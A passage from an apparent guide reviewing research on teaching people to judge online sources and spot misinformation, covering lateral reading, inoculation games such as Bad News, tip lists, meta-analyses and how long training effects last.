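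Ruth could use all four steps on the post about the capsules. She would stop before following the link to the shop. To investigate the source, she would look up the man's name in the register of licensed doctors. To find better coverage, she would look for a health agency's page on the extract, which may be enough to check the claim regardless of who the man is. If he mentions a clinical trial, she would trace it and check whether the researchers measured blood pressure and whether they studied people or rats.

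### A lesson that compares two ways of reading

Pupils may not see why they should leave a page that looks good. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested a set of lessons, one of which addresses this problem. The teacher first demonstrates the wrong method by judging a site aloud without leaving it. Then the pupils work in groups to check the site by looking elsewhere, and the class compares what each method revealed.

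The first example in the lesson is the Against Malaria Foundation's website. Its address ends in .com, its text is very simple and it has red donation buttons, so pupils who judge by appearance are likely to distrust it. When they look elsewhere, they find that GiveWell, an organisation that rates charities, considers the foundation highly cost-effective. The second example is a Twitter post by Joseph Mercola, a doctor with more than 280,000 followers who described his website as the number one natural health site. Pupils read on Wikipedia that he sells dietary supplements and that the American drug regulator warned him and his company three times about illegal claims for their products.

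The order is well chosen, because pupils who meet only front groups may come to expect a scandal whenever they look elsewhere, and start to treat the search as an accusation. Wineburg and colleagues also ask pupils to explain how they know the other sources they used are trustworthy. Some pupils will write "because it came up first", which gives the teacher a reason to go back to step four.

### Trials in schools and colleges

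Wineburg and colleagues tested six of these lessons in an urban school district in the American Midwest in 2019. Regular teachers, after some training, taught the 50-minute lessons over three months in a compulsory course on government. The researchers compared 271 of their pupils with 228 who took the usual course, and found that the pupils who had the lessons improved significantly more. According to Andrews, these pupils' test scores doubled, but they still earned only half of the available points.

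This is good evidence that ordinary teachers can teach the skill in about five hours. It is weaker evidence of better discernment, because pupils who had simply become more suspicious could have gained points on four of the six test tasks. In those four, pupils had to recognise a weakness, such as a hidden sponsor or a photograph from an anonymous account. In the other two, they had to prefer a good source to a bad one, for example a well-referenced Wikipedia article to a university-hosted page written by a student or a campaign group.

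After an earlier pilot with 441 pupils, the researchers read the pupils' answers and talked to their teachers. They concluded that they had taught too many strategies, so they gave more of the time to lateral reading.

Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral reading*, put four one-hour online modules into a university nutrition course, with videos, exercises and recordings of an expert at work. The 87 students' average test score rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. The study had no comparison group, but half the students took the two versions of the test in one order and half in the reverse order, and both halves improved. Although the modules were about nutrition, the test covered social and political issues, so the students could use the method on a new subject.

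Students who check other sites may still judge a source badly. In one task, students had to say whether a website was a trustworthy source on global warming. Fossil fuel companies had funded the site. Before the course, three of the 87 students looked at any other site. Afterwards, 67 did, but only 36 of them questioned the website's credibility for a good reason. The other 31 decided that it was credible or rejected it for an irrelevant reason, and a teacher who only checked whether students opened new tabs would wrongly count them as successes.

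Moore and Hancock (2022), in *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience*, studied a one-hour online course for people of about Ruth's generation. The 143 people who took it had an average age of 67. They judged three true and three false headlines before the course and six different ones afterwards. Their overall accuracy rose from 64 to 85 per cent, while the accuracy of 238 people who did not take the course went from 55 to 57 per cent. The last two rows of the table show discernment and response bias, calculated from the percentages above them.

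| Course participants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines judged correctly | 52% | 88% |
| False headlines judged correctly | 75% | 82% |
| d′ | 0.72 | 2.09 |
| c | +0.31 | −0.13 |

Most of the gain came from participants believing more of the true headlines. They had leaned towards distrust before the course, which removed this bias and made them much better at telling true headlines from false ones. The share of headlines they said they had looked up rose from 4 to 71 per cent.

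The real benefit is probably smaller. Participants had chosen to take the course, although the results were similar when Moore and Hancock compared them only with people who said they would have liked to take it. The second test came right after the course, when its advice was fresh. All 12 headlines also came from stories that the fact-checking site Snopes had already judged, so participants could find the answer by searching, which they couldn't do for a new claim that no one had checked.

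Other trials suggest the method can be taught to large numbers of pupils. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues studied 2,278 Canadian pupils who took a course called CTRL-F (*Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*). In *Civic Online Reasoning Across the Curriculum* (2022), 574 pupils improved after biology and geography teachers built the method into their lessons, though the study only compared scores before and after.

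### Whether the gains last

Nygren and Efimova (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, report less encouraging results from Sweden. They tested a workshop in which pupils practised checking news with digital tools for about half an hour and then discussed it with their teacher. Three months later, the pupils were not significantly better than a control group at judging news, and they did not report using the tools more often. Longer workshops in particular subjects, several of which included lateral reading, also had no significant long-term effect.

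An earlier trial of the same workshop found an effect of 0.65 standard deviations soon after the lesson. An effect of that size would probably have shown up in the Swedish study, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed. The researchers planned for 1,000 pupils but got usable data from only 459, divided among several kinds of lesson. They also could not fully control which classes got which lesson. The most likely explanation is that half an hour is too short, which fits the better results from courses of four to six hours. But nobody tested those courses three months later in the same way, so a school shouldn't assume their effects last.

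### Knowing the technique and bothering to use it

People may know how to check a source but not think it worth the trouble. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) compared teaching lateral reading with paying people to be right. British adults saw one Facebook post about a scientific topic and judged whether its claims were scientifically valid. Some first saw a pop-up with tips on lateral reading and click restraint. Some could double their 70 pence fee by answering correctly.

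In the first experiment, with 2,384 people, neither made much difference to the share of correct answers, which was 78 per cent without help. Many of the sources were familiar, and people relied on what they already thought of them. Two posts reported the same research in similar words, but 91 per cent of people judged the BBC post correctly, compared with 77 per cent for the *Daily Mail* post. The second experiment used sources that few of its 3,003 participants knew. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

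| | No payment | Payment for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No tips | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Tips | 66.2% | 72.9% |

Payment raised accuracy by nearly 7 percentage points. The tips raised it by less than 2, which could be due to chance, although they increased reported use of the techniques more than payment did. Payment seems to have worked by making people take more time. Those who were paid spent 48 seconds on the post instead of 33, while those who saw only the tips spent 34.

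This was a weak test of lateral reading as a skill, because participants looked at the pop-up for about 11 seconds and had no practice. It does show how little a reminder can do, and that people have some ability to judge claims but don't use it without a reason. A teacher can't pay pupils, but she can give marks for correct verdicts on sources, or set tasks where a wrong verdict spoils the pupil's own work. Payment may help less with judging political claims. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (2024) describes an experiment with 350 American online workers that offered a ten-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

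Goodsett, writing for university librarians, thinks any method of this kind takes too much willpower, because readers have to interrupt themselves just when a post has caught their interest. Goodsett would keep teaching fact-checking but would also have students change what appears in their feeds so that they have less to check. Ruth, for example, could follow a health agency and unfollow accounts that sell remedies. Panizza and colleagues point out that switching between tabs is awkward on a phone, where most people read social media. A class that practises only on laptops therefore leaves out the kind of checking pupils would have to do at home.

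### Combining the search with the content

Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, found larger effects for lateral reading than for three older approaches to teaching source evaluation. They describe lateral reading as mostly disregarding content and relying on what third parties say about the source. Following that description literally would be a mistake, because reputable publishers sometimes print bad articles and lobby groups sometimes report sound studies.

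Skilled readers do use the content, but they often read it after finding out who wrote it. One of the fact-checkers spent eight seconds on the College's site before he looked the organisation up. When he came back to the article on bullying, he recognised its advice that "no group should be singled out" as an argument against programmes to protect gay pupils. He said he would never have seen this from the article alone.

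Breakstone and colleagues devoted one of their four modules to judging evidence, and many sourcing lessons also include some work on content. None of the trials described here compared lateral reading alone with lateral reading plus content assessment, so they can't show how much content assessment adds. But the 31 students who left the climate site and still misjudged it, or rejected it for a poor reason, had learned to find other pages without learning to judge what they found there, which is a good reason to try teaching both.

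### When a search makes things worse

The most serious evidence against telling people to search comes from Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They gave Americans popular news articles, most of them within two or three days of publication, and had professional fact-checkers judge the same articles. In the first experiment, people encouraged to search online were 5.7 percentage points more likely to believe a false or misleading article than people who were not.

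In the second study, participants judged an article, searched online, and judged it again. Belief in false articles rose by 7.1 points after the search. Of those who had at first correctly called an article false or misleading, 17.6 per cent changed their answer to true. Only 5.8 per cent of those who had at first wrongly called it true changed their answer to false or misleading. The effect was similar for articles that were three to six months old (6.6 points) and for articles about COVID-19 (6.7 points).

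Aslett and colleagues think many of these people ran into data voids, which are topics on which a search engine finds little reliable material. Unreliable sites copy each other's stories, so a searcher finds several pages that seem to confirm the first. These sites also repeat unusual phrases, so anyone who searches for such a phrase finds mostly their pages. In a fifth experiment, which recorded people's search results, the harm was concentrated among those who got low-quality results. Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles from low-quality sources, so part of the effect was a general shift towards belief.

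The results don't show that lateral reading fails, because the participants were told to search but not taught how, and many may have looked up the story instead of the publisher. Their instructions did come from an organisation that gives this kind of advice to the public, though. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a 2023 study, 104 people by contrast found misleading videos less credible after an internet search, but their average rating fell only from 2.2 to 1.9. All the videos were misleading, so the study can't show how searching would affect belief in accurate ones.

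A teacher can reduce the risk by having pupils look up the publisher before the story, and search in their own words instead of pasting in the headline. Pupils should also learn to count five sites that repeat one report as a single source. If a story is a few hours old and only unfamiliar sites carry it, the best answer may be "I don't know yet".

### When there is nothing independent to find

When a reader finds nothing written about a source, what that means depends on how likely someone was to write about it. Almost every practising doctor appears in an official register, so if the man with the capsules is missing from it, Ruth has a strong reason to doubt him. But suppose a small group runs a local website, and journalists have exposed only 5 per cent of front groups that size and wrongly accused 1 per cent of honest ones. A search that finds no criticism then raises the chance that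 the group is honest only from 50 to 51 per cent, though pupils easily mistake that result for a clean record.

Readers who look elsewhere also need to reach sources they already have some reason to trust. A 14-year-old may know few of these, unlike a fact-checker. Nygren and Efimova cite research in which students without enough background knowledge got lost when they read laterally. Lessons therefore need to teach some facts about sources, such as which body licenses doctors, how a newspaper differs from a campaign group, and how to use the references at the end of a Wikipedia article.

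Another problem is that search engines now often show an AI-written summary above the list of results or in place of it. The American trials of lateral reading took place before this was common. A pupil who reads only the summary can't practise click restraint, because the program has already chosen the sources and merged them into one paragraph. A summary about the Employment Policies Institute could combine the institute's description of itself with a reporter's account of the missing office, and the pupil might not see which was which. AI summaries can also contain errors of their own.

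The steps still work if pupils treat the summary as another page to check. They can scroll down to the ordinary results, or open the summary's links and find out who wrote each page. One useful exercise is to give the class a summary about a lobby group and have them write the source of each sentence beside it. They then cross out any sentence that comes only from the group itself and see what is left.

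## Teaching manipulation tactics, short tips and practice with feedback

Looking up a source takes a minute or more, and a reader can scroll past dozens of posts in that time. Some teaching methods therefore focus on what readers can see in the post itself. Inoculation trains them to recognise tactics common in manipulative messages, and lists of tips tell them what to look out for. Both are cheap enough to offer to millions of people, but researchers disagree about whether they improve discernment or mostly make people more suspicious.

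### How inoculation works

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He thought that hearing a weak version of an argument could prepare people to resist a stronger one, as a vaccine made from a weakened virus prepares the immune system to fight the full-strength virus. McGuire was concerned with attacks on particular attitudes, but recent versions of inoculation teach the tactics behind many false claims, so that people can recognise them on any subject. Inoculation is the most prominent form of prebunking, which is training given before people encounter false claims.

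*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) describes two parts that any inoculation needs. The first is a warning to people that someone may try to manipulate them, which gives them a reason to defend themselves. The second is a weakened example of a falsehood or a tactic, with an explanation of how to spot and refute it. By this definition, a list of tips without examples is not inoculation.

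In the best-known version, an online game called Bad News, the player runs a fake news site and tries to gain followers. Each of the six levels teaches one tactic: impersonating someone, stirring up negative emotions, dividing people into hostile camps, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling (provoking people to get attention). Players earn points for using each tactic well, on the theory that people recognise a tactic more easily once they have used it. Harmony Square is a similar game about an election in a peaceful town. For people who won't play a game, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about manipulation techniques, which they describe in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022).

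A teacher could do something similar with the post about the capsules. She first warns the class that people who sell cures sometimes try to make readers angry or afraid. Then she shows an exaggerated version of the post, which begins "Drug companies are praying you never read this". The pupils name the tactic and explain why a hint of a cover-up isn't evidence that the capsules work. Finally, they write an equally manipulative advertisement for tap water.

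In this lesson, unlike in sourcing and lateral reading, pupils don't ask who wrote a post or what the author knows. That makes it useful when the author is anonymous or a search finds nothing. But because true posts can use manipulation tactics and false ones can avoid them, the lesson helps only to the extent that the tactics are more common in false posts than in true ones.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, used a language model to label the tactics in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had reviewed, most of them false or misleading. About 65 per cent appealed to authority, about 65 per cent to emotion and 30 per cent to fear. These counts can't show how well a tactic separates false claims from true ones, because honest messages use the same tactics. For example, a leaflet in which doctors warn that untreated high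 blood pressure can cause a stroke appeals to both authority and fear.

Suppose that 10 per cent of honest items appeal to fear, and that Ruth sees 1,000 items in a year, of which 50 are false. About 15 of the false items and 95 of the honest ones will appeal to fear. If she rejected every item that did so, she would reject about six honest items for every false one.

### What players of Bad News learned

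Early studies mostly measured whether training reduced belief in false items. Of the 42 studies in the meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, 31 measured belief in false items and only 12 reported discernment. In a typical experiment from 2020, Basol and others had 196 people rate invented tweets, play either Bad News or Tetris, and rate the tweets again. People who had played Bad News rated the false tweets as less reliable than before, and the drop was 0.60 standard deviations larger than among the Tetris players. But the experiment used 18 false tweets and only three true ones, too few to show reliably how the game affected belief in true tweets.

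Four teams of Canadian psychology students repeated the experiment with 24 false tweets and eight true ones (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023, *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*). The table shows how far, in standard deviations, ratings fell among the 180 students who played Bad News.

| Team | Fall for false tweets | Fall for true tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Bad News Bears | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Fake News Dudes | 0.62 | 0.56 |
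| pHackers | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Team Bikes | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| All four | 0.58 | 0.51 |

All four teams confirmed that the game lowers belief in false tweets, but it lowered belief in true tweets nearly as much. Only Team Bikes found a significantly larger drop for false tweets, and barely (p = 0.04). Discernment, measured by the area under the ROC curve, did not change in the combined data. The results were about eight times as likely if the game had no effect on discernment as if it had one.

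Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) had already reached the same conclusion in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, which applied ROC analysis to other researchers' data from five earlier studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a related game. When the true and false items were comparable, the games did not help players tell them apart, and players called more items of both kinds false.

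Modirrousta-Galian and Higham compare this to campaigns that explained mental illness as a biological disease. The campaigns reduced blame, but they also encouraged the belief that mental illness is untreatable, which could make employers and landlords turn people away. The researchers give two possible explanations for a change in response bias. Players may have decided to demand more evidence before calling something true, or the game may have made all news seem less truthful to them. Either way, a player who later reads an accurate report about vaccines is less likely to believe it.

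### Two meta-analyses that disagree

The inoculation researchers replied with a much larger analysis. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos improved discernment without making participants more sceptical or more credulous overall.

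*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pools 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation and media literacy training both made people stricter about what they accepted as true, but no better at telling true from false. Paying people to be accurate did improve this discernment, without making them stricter, as it did in the lateral reading experiment with British adults. Training did improve discernment after three to four weeks, but people were also stricter by then.

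Both analyses have weaknesses. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford praises the open data and preregistration behind the 33 experiments but notes that they all come from one research group. Adding more experiments of the same kind wouldn't remove any flaw they share. The rival analysis draws on more research groups, but only 729 people in its main comparison had received inoculation, and it excluded people who chose the middle of a rating scale.

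Stafford suggests that unrealistic test items might be one such flaw. If every false item in a test uses a conspiracy theory or an insult and every true item is a dull factual headline, someone who has learned to spot those tactics will do very well, and her d′ will go up. On a test with some frightening true stories and some calmly written false ones, the same skill may not help her at all. Both analyses could therefore be right about the materials they cover. Before relying on a study's result, a school should check whether the test items resemble what its pupils read.

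### Adding practice with feedback

Players of Bad News spend most of the game producing manipulative posts and get little practice in recognising honest ones. Leder and colleagues tested whether an exercise at the end could correct this. In their first experiment, 191 people rated a set of social media posts, played the game, and then rated a new set that included both misinformation and real news.

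Half of the players got feedback on the new set of headlines. They rated each one and chose which of the game's six tactics it used, if any. They then learned whether their rating was right, whether the headline was real, and which tactic it used. They could also ask for more information about the tactics. A week later, everyone rated the first set of posts again. The players who had received feedback were better at recognising both misinformation and real news than those who had only played the game. A second experiment with 321 people tested other kinds of feedback and confirmed the benefit.

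Leder and colleagues then added feedback exercises to the public versions of Bad News and Harmony Square and collected data from 4,418 players in four more studies. Players who got feedback again showed better discernment, mainly because they got better at recognising real news. This is evidence that practice can remove the excess suspicion a game causes, but it is weaker than that from the first two experiments because the researchers compared players from different periods and could not assign them at random.

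Everyone in these comparisons had played a game, so the comparisons can't show whether the game is necessary. Practice with feedback might work just as well without it. The pooled analysis of prebunking found no significant effect of feedback alone, but that comparison included only 57 people, far too few to rule out a useful effect. A teacher with only 20 minutes could reasonably skip the game and spend the time on mixed examples with feedback.

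Another possible correction is to tell people that manipulative wording doesn't make a claim false. Guo and colleagues tested this with 749 American adults. One group read about 13 kinds of persuasion tactic, practised spotting them in three claims with feedback, and then read this reminder. Everyone rated seven true and 13 false claims on a seven-point scale. The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider for this group than for people who had read nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

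The training helped more with unfamiliar subjects, where the gap widened by 0.42 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 for familiar ones. This makes sense, because people who know nothing about a subject can judge a claim by little except how it is written. Ruth's question about the extract involves an unfamiliar subject. Belief in true claims was almost identical in every group, at 5.08 to 5.09, so the training did not make people more suspicious of them.

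It is less clear that the reminder was responsible, since people who learned the tactics without it didn't become more suspicious of true claims either. Guo and colleagues found a difference when they gave the same material to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. Without the reminder, the model's average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its ratings of false ones didn't fall. With the reminder, it rated true claims higher than before. For people, the reminder is a sensible precaution that adds only one sentence. All the false claims in the trial were written by AI, and fewer people finished the longer training (85 per cent, against 92 per cent in the other groups), so the effect could be smaller for ordinary misinformation and less motivated readers.

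### Short lists of tips

Tips are even easier to deliver than games. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment* (Guess and colleagues, 2020) tested Facebook's ten tips for spotting false news. People who saw them rated both mainstream and false headlines as less accurate, but the drop was larger for the false ones. The difference between the two ratings therefore grew by 26.5 per cent in a national sample of Americans and 17.5 per cent in a highly educated online sample in India.

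Several weeks later, Guess and colleagues could still measure the gain in the United States but not in India. The tips had no effect on people in a largely rural part of northern India, where far fewer people used social media. A school or health service should therefore test tips on its own audience first. The tips also made readers trust mainstream news less, and that loss could outweigh the gain where nearly all the news they see is accurate.

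Hoes and colleagues tested tips, fact-checks and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three methods lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones. Stafford treats this study as independent support for the critics of inoculation, but it tested other methods, so it is stronger evidence against careless tips than against the inoculation games.

Dobber, Strikovic and Tulin (2026), in *Rhyme or reason*, note that true information has lost credibility even in studies that played down the chance of meeting misinformation, so the wording of a warning may not be the main problem. They suspect that lists ask too much of readers. The list that Hoes and colleagues used had eight suggestions, including checking one's own biases and leaving the story to investigate the site, and few people will remember them all while scrolling through a feed.

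Dobber and colleagues tested a single Dutch rhyme, which translates as "Does it feel odd? That means it is not true!" They compared it with a conventional set of tips and with an article about Formula 1 racing. The 441 Dutch adults in the analysis then judged seven news posts. Those who had read the rhyme got 4.77 right on average, compared with 4.43 for the tips and 4.40 for the racing article. Two days later, with seven different posts, the rhyme group averaged 4.07 and the tips group 4.02.

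By the retest, the rhyme's small lead over the tips had disappeared. Scores also fell overall, but that may only mean that the second set of posts was harder. This can't be checked because the researchers did not retest the people who had read about racing. Four of the first seven posts were false, so the rhyme group could also have gained by being more suspicious of every post. The rule is bad advice in many cases because surprising things are often true. Participants in the study of AI health advice already gave too little credit to accurate but unexpected advice. Liquorice can raise blood pressure, for example, but if Ruth's doctor told her so, following the rhyme would lead her to disbelieve it.

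### A game against a checklist

In *Chaos creator*, Goodsett (2024) compared teaching first-year university students with a version of the CRAAP checklist and with a classroom game based on Bad News. Goodsett randomly assigned whole classes to one or the other and taught both in 50-minute sessions of a writing course. In the game, teams of three or four students competed for followers by choosing which misleading tweets to share.

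The students judged eight invented tweets before the session and eight different ones after it. Six in each set used a manipulation tactic and two were reliable. The table shows the average score per tweet out of 7, with higher scores for more accurate judgments. These figures come from Goodsett's scores for individual tweets. For the checklist group's reliable tweets, they come from subtracting those scores from the total.

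| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Game: manipulative tweets | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Game: reliable tweets | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Checklist: manipulative tweets | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| Checklist: reliable tweets | 3.4 | 3.3 |

Students who played the game got slightly better at judging manipulative tweets and clearly worse at judging reliable ones. Their total score hardly changed, because they judged three times as many manipulative tweets as reliable ones. With equal numbers of each, their total would have fallen. The checklist group's total fell further, mostly because they did much worse on the tweet that impersonated someone.

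Goodsett concludes that the game works better than the checklist but can make students too sceptical. The first conclusion depends on the mix of tweets. The second is based on only two reliable tweets in each test, and most of the drop came from one of them, which may have been hard to believe. The reported group sizes add up to 268 students, but the study gives a total of 258. Even so, the pattern is the same as in the Canadian replications.

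Students in both groups also became more confident, although neither group's total score improved. On a seven-point scale, confidence rose from 4.79 to 5.49 in the game group and from 4.56 to 5.10 in the checklist group. Goodsett also found that even the quietest classes became lively during the game. A teacher could easily mistake this enthusiasm and confidence for signs that the lesson had worked.

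### Whether people want the training

Participants in most of these studies were students or paid volunteers, but other people can decline the training. Johnson and Madsen (2024), in *Inoculation hesitancy*, asked 151 American adults about short training videos against misinformation. On a seven-point scale, respondents gave their own ability to detect misinformation a mean rating of 5.49 and the average person's 3.95. They thought the videos would benefit other people more than themselves, and rated their own likelihood of watching at 4.52, slightly above the middle of the scale.

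Johnson and Madsen then asked 210 other Americans how likely they would be to watch such videos from five different sources.

| Who made the videos | Everyone | Democratic voters | Republican voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard University | 4.52 | 4.93 | 3.60 |
| The Democratic Party | 3.46 | 4.15 | 1.90 |
| Meta, the owner of Facebook | 3.21 | – | – |
| The Republican Party | 2.48 | 2.14 | 3.04 |
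| The Russian government | 2.22 | – | – |

Some of this reluctance is good judgment, as when someone turns down lessons from the Russian government on spotting propaganda. But the same caution keeps people away from courses that could help them. In the first survey, people who found their own government extremely untrustworthy rated their likelihood of watching at 3.57, compared with 5.53 for those who found it moderately trustworthy. A voluntary course may therefore attract mostly people who already trust institutions. Real take-up is probably lower than these figures suggest, because some people who say they would watch a video won't do so.

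One solution is to show the videos as advertisements. Johnson and Madsen report that when researchers did this on YouTube, viewers' recognition of manipulation techniques improved by 5 to 6 per cent, a smaller gain than in the laboratory. Another is to have someone the audience already trusts present the material. For Ruth, that might be a nurse at her surgery.

Pupils have to attend the lesson, but they can still dismiss it. A teacher can address their doubts openly by having them look up who made the game before they play it. They will find that the University of Cambridge and the Global Engagement Center, a US government body, funded Bad News and Harmony Square. The class can then discuss whether these funders would have a reason to mislead them, and what evidence would settle that question.

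### Telling discernment from suspicion in a class's results

To measure a lesson's effect, a teacher needs a test with equal numbers of true and false posts. Half the posts of each kind should use emotional language and half should be calm. A true emotional post could be a flood warning, and a false calm one could be an invented statistic in a dry report. Without this mix, the teacher can't tell whether pupils are judging the claims or just reacting to the tone.

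In an invented class, 25 pupils judge 16 posts before a lesson on manipulation tactics and 16 similar ones afterwards. Each test has four posts of each kind, so the pupils make 100 judgments per kind. The table shows how many times out of 100 they accept each kind of post in each test.

| Kind of post | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| True, calm | 80 | 81 |
| True, emotional | 70 | 45 |
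| False, calm | 45 | 44 |
| False, emotional | 45 | 22 |

After the lesson, the pupils were more suspicious but no better at telling true posts from false ones. They accepted 66 false posts, down from 90, but they also accepted 24 fewer true ones, so they judged 65 per cent of the posts correctly both times. By the formulas given earlier, d′ went from 0.80 to 0.77 and c from −0.27 to +0.05. A teacher who looked only at the false posts would think the lesson had worked.

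The separate rows also show that judgments of calm posts hardly changed, while the pupils rejected far more of the emotional ones, whether they were true or false. They have learned to treat emotional language as a sign of falsehood. In the next lesson, the teacher should give them true emotional posts to judge, with the answer straight after each one. The teacher can also ask what tactic each post uses and, as a separate question, what evidence there is that it's true or false. If a pupil names the tactic correctly and then gives it as her evidence, the teacher can see that she is confusing the two.

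The teacher needs a comparison class too, since people may become stricter just from taking a test twice. In the Canadian experiments, even the students who played Tetris became slightly stricter the second time. If she has only one class, half the pupils can take the two sets of posts in the opposite order, so that an unusually hard set doesn't look like an effect of the lesson. With 25 pupils and 16 posts, a change in d′ of less than about 0.4 could plausibly be due to chance, and the threshold is higher if one or two confusing posts caused most of the errors.

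## Choosing a programme and making its effects last

A school that wants to teach source judgment has to choose a method, set the number of hours and find a teacher. The broadest evidence comes from the meta-analysis by Fendt and colleagues, which pools 246 results from 64 controlled studies with 17,120 participants. There are more results than studies because many studies measured several things, such as how pupils searched and how they rated websites. The meta-analysis excludes courses that teach only how to check claims.

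On average, trained groups scored 0.42 standard deviations (g) higher than control groups. If scores follow a bell curve, a pupil in the middle of a trained class would do better than about 66 per cent of pupils in an untrained class. The table shows the average for each approach. Historical thinking means the three habits that Wineburg observed in historians, and multiple document literacy means combining several texts while keeping track of who said what.

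| Approach | Studies | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral reading | 14 | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.75 |
| Historical thinking | 7 | 0.42 | 0.31 to 0.52 |
| Sourcing | 23 | 0.41 | 0.30 to 0.51 |
| Multiple document literacy | 20 | 0.35 | 0.24 to 0.45 |

Fendt and colleagues conclude that lateral reading works better than the other approaches, but the intervals overlap. The difference between lateral reading and the other three combined has a p-value of 0.093, which they count as significant because they set the threshold at 10 per cent instead of the usual 5. The studies also differed in their pupils, tests and countries, any of which could explain a gap of this size.

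The effect also depended on what researchers measured. It was largest for knowledge about sources (0.52) and search behaviour (0.51), smaller for reasoning (0.42), and smallest for judging how credible a source is (0.29). Credibility judgment is the closest of the four to discernment, so a school that cares about discernment should expect an effect closer to 0.29 than to 0.42. With an effect of 0.29, a pupil in the middle of the trained class would do better than about 61 per cent of the untrained class.

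This also affects the ranking of the approaches. Fendt and colleagues point out that some studies gave the lowest score to anyone who hadn't used the strategy, even if they had reached the right verdict. On such a test, a course in lateral reading could do well just by getting pupils to open new tabs. The article doesn't give separate credibility judgment results for each approach, so it's unclear whether lateral reading is ahead on the outcome that matters most.

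### How much the effects vary

The confidence interval for the overall average is narrow, from 0.35 to 0.49, but the result of one school's course could be far from that average. The prediction interval, which shows where the true effect in a new study of the same kind would probably fall, runs from −0.33 to 1.17.

An interval like this covers about two standard deviations on either side of the average, so the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.37. Zero is then 1.1 standard deviations below the average (0.42 ÷ 0.37). If the effects follow a bell curve, about 13 per cent of them would be negative, meaning that the training left people worse off on that measure. About 15 per cent would be above 0.8, which researchers usually call large. By the same calculation, about 15 per cent of the effects on credibility judgment alone would be negative.

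A course can help on one measure and hurt on another, so this doesn't mean that one course in eight does harm. Fendt and colleagues separate the variation between studies from the variation between results within a study, but they label the two inconsistently, so it is unclear which is larger. Either way, a good average doesn't guarantee that a course will work in a particular school, so the school needs to test its own pupils.

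### Whether disappointing results are missing

The average will be too high if researchers tend to publish successes but not failures, which is known as publication bias. Fendt and colleagues think it is unlikely here. Small studies did not report clearly larger effects than big ones, and a procedure for filling in missing studies added none. Another correction lowered the average only slightly, to 0.36.

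One of their own checks, a z-curve analysis, points the other way. It measures how far significant results clear the threshold for significance. If many only just clear it, researchers probably ran other tests that gave non-significant results. The method uses this pattern to estimate what share of all the tests, published or not, would have been significant. The estimate was 16 per cent, with an interval from 6 to 32 per cent, yet 51 per cent of the results in the meta-analysis were significant. Researchers often read such a gap as a sign of selective reporting.

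Suppose researchers reported 100 results, 51 of them significant. If those 51 were 16 per cent of all their tests, they ran about 319 tests and left about 219 unreported. Even at 32 per cent, they would have left about 59 unreported.

These numbers are rough because many of the 246 results come from the same pupils and so are not independent. But the more reassuring checks mainly detect small studies with inflated effects, and could easily miss a team that measured five outcomes and reported the best two. Selective reporting therefore seems more likely than Fendt and colleagues allow, and the true average could be lower than 0.36. They had hoped to reanalyse the original data, but fewer than a fifth of the authors they contacted replied.

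### Short lessons, months later

Few of the 64 studies tested people again after a delay, so the meta-analysis mostly describes what people can do soon after a course. In the Swedish study, Nygren and Efimova tested pupils again after three months. Neither the fact-checking workshop nor the Bad News game, which other classes at the same school played for about half an hour, had a significant effect on pupils' judgments by then.

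The clearest disappointment was that pupils' behaviour barely changed. Right after this kind of workshop, more than half of participants usually start using digital tools such as reverse image search, which finds where else a picture has appeared. But three months after this workshop, 13 per cent of the workshop group said they had used any such tool during the test, compared with 12 per cent before the workshop. In the control group, the figure rose from 14 to 15 per cent.

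Uppsala University announced in *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) that short lessons have no long-term effect, but the data don't rule one out. The researchers tested the game's players on four tweets and workshop pupils on two Facebook posts, and analysed each item separately because pupils answered so inconsistently across them. The results for single tweets are compatible with lasting improvements of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. The control group had only 79 pupils, who were further on in school and more often on academic tracks than the other pupils. Classes in any group could also take other lessons on misinformation between the two tests, which would have made the groups more alike.

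Those other lessons are harder to dismiss as too short. They belonged to five subjects, from history to art, and each set was spread over three lessons. The 255 pupils who took at least one set took 1.4 on average, or about three and a half hours of teaching if every set was as long as the psychology one, which took two and a half hours. On average, both these pupils and the 204 who took none rated true and false news as more reliable in the second test than in the first. The rise among those who had the lessons was 0.04 standard deviations larger for true news and 0.01 smaller for false news, but neither difference was significant. The lessons ran between January and March and the final test was in April, so for some classes the delay was much shorter than three months.

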